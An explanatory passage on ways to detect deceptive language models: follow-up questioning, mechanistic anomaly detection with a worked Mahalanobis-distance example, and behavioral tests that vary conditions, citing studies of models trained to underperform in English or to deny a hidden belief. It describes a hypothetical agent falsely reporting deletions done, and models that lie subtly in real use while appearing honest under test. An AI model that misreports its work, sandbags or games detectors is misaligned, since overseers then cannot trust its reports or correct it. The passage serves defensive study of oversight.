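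A follow-up question can reveal only what the model believes when it answers, or what it can work out from the conversation. The mailbox agent has the log, so it could recognize that its report is false even if it never considered the truth while writing. If the evidence isn't in the conversation and the model has no relevant belief, it can't judge whether its statement was true. The model trained to promote Bird Labs may have been in this position with free users. Training a model against any monitor, including one that uses follow-up questions, can also weaken the monitor.

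### Looking for unusual processing

Another approach, mechanistic anomaly detection, does not require examples of deception. A developer records a model's internal activity in situations they trust, then flags activity that looks very different.

Suppose that two numbers in the activations, x and y, have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.9 in trusted cases. One measure of how unusual a new case is, called the squared Mahalanobis distance, is

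D² = (x² − 2 × 0.9xy + y²)/(1 − 0.9²)

D² is about 4 when x = 2 and y = 2, and 80 when x = 2 and y = −2. In both cases x and y are equally far from their averages, but the second combination is very unusual. D² might therefore catch a deception that combines individually ordinary steps in a new way.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many ways of describing a model's internal activity and scoring how unusual it was. Some worked well on some tasks, but none worked on every model and task. They conclude that the method may be useful in low-stakes settings, but probably needs better detectors and better tests before anyone relies on it in high-stakes ones.

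Anomalies aren't always deceptive, so an agent doing an honest but unfamiliar job may cause many false alarms. Deception may also look normal. If an agent uses the same computation after every job to choose the report "All eligible threads have been deleted", that computation is no more unusual when the report is false. If the developer fails to notice false reports among the trusted cases, later false reports will also look normal.

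### Changing the situation and comparing the behavior

Behavioral tests can detect deception even when nothing in the activations represents it. An operator can run the mailbox agent twice, changing only whether the deletion succeeds. If the agent makes the same claim both times, its report does not depend on the truth. The operator can also add runs in which the user promises to inspect the mailbox, to see whether the chance of discovery changes the report.

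Cooney and colleagues trained models that would fail different tests of this kind. One did badly on mathematics questions in English but normally in any other language, so a tester could expose it by translating the questions. Another answered as if the user were female but denied knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I was very pleased" into French, it used the feminine "contente". The two Qwen 3.6 27B models trained to keep this kind of secret relied on the trained gender in an average of 78% of cases on similar questions from outside the training data.

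Since a model's beliefs can depend on the context, one such translation doesn't prove that a denial was a lie. Cooney and colleagues recommend checking several contexts and taking care not to change the belief during the test. For example, starting the model's answer with part of the supposed secret may give the model a belief it didn't have before.

The tester also has to vary the right condition. For example, a tester who only uses English won't discover that a model behaves differently in other languages. Rare deception takes many runs to find. If an agent lies in 1% of runs, a tester needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one lie, even if they recognize every lie.

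Cooney and colleagues warn that a model that recognizes a test of a lie detector could lie more obviously during the test and more subtly in real use, making the detector look better than it is. An operator can rely less on tests by checking the results of real jobs. For the mailbox agent, this means counting the remaining threads, which works regardless of how the agent produced its report, but most claims that agents make are harder to check.
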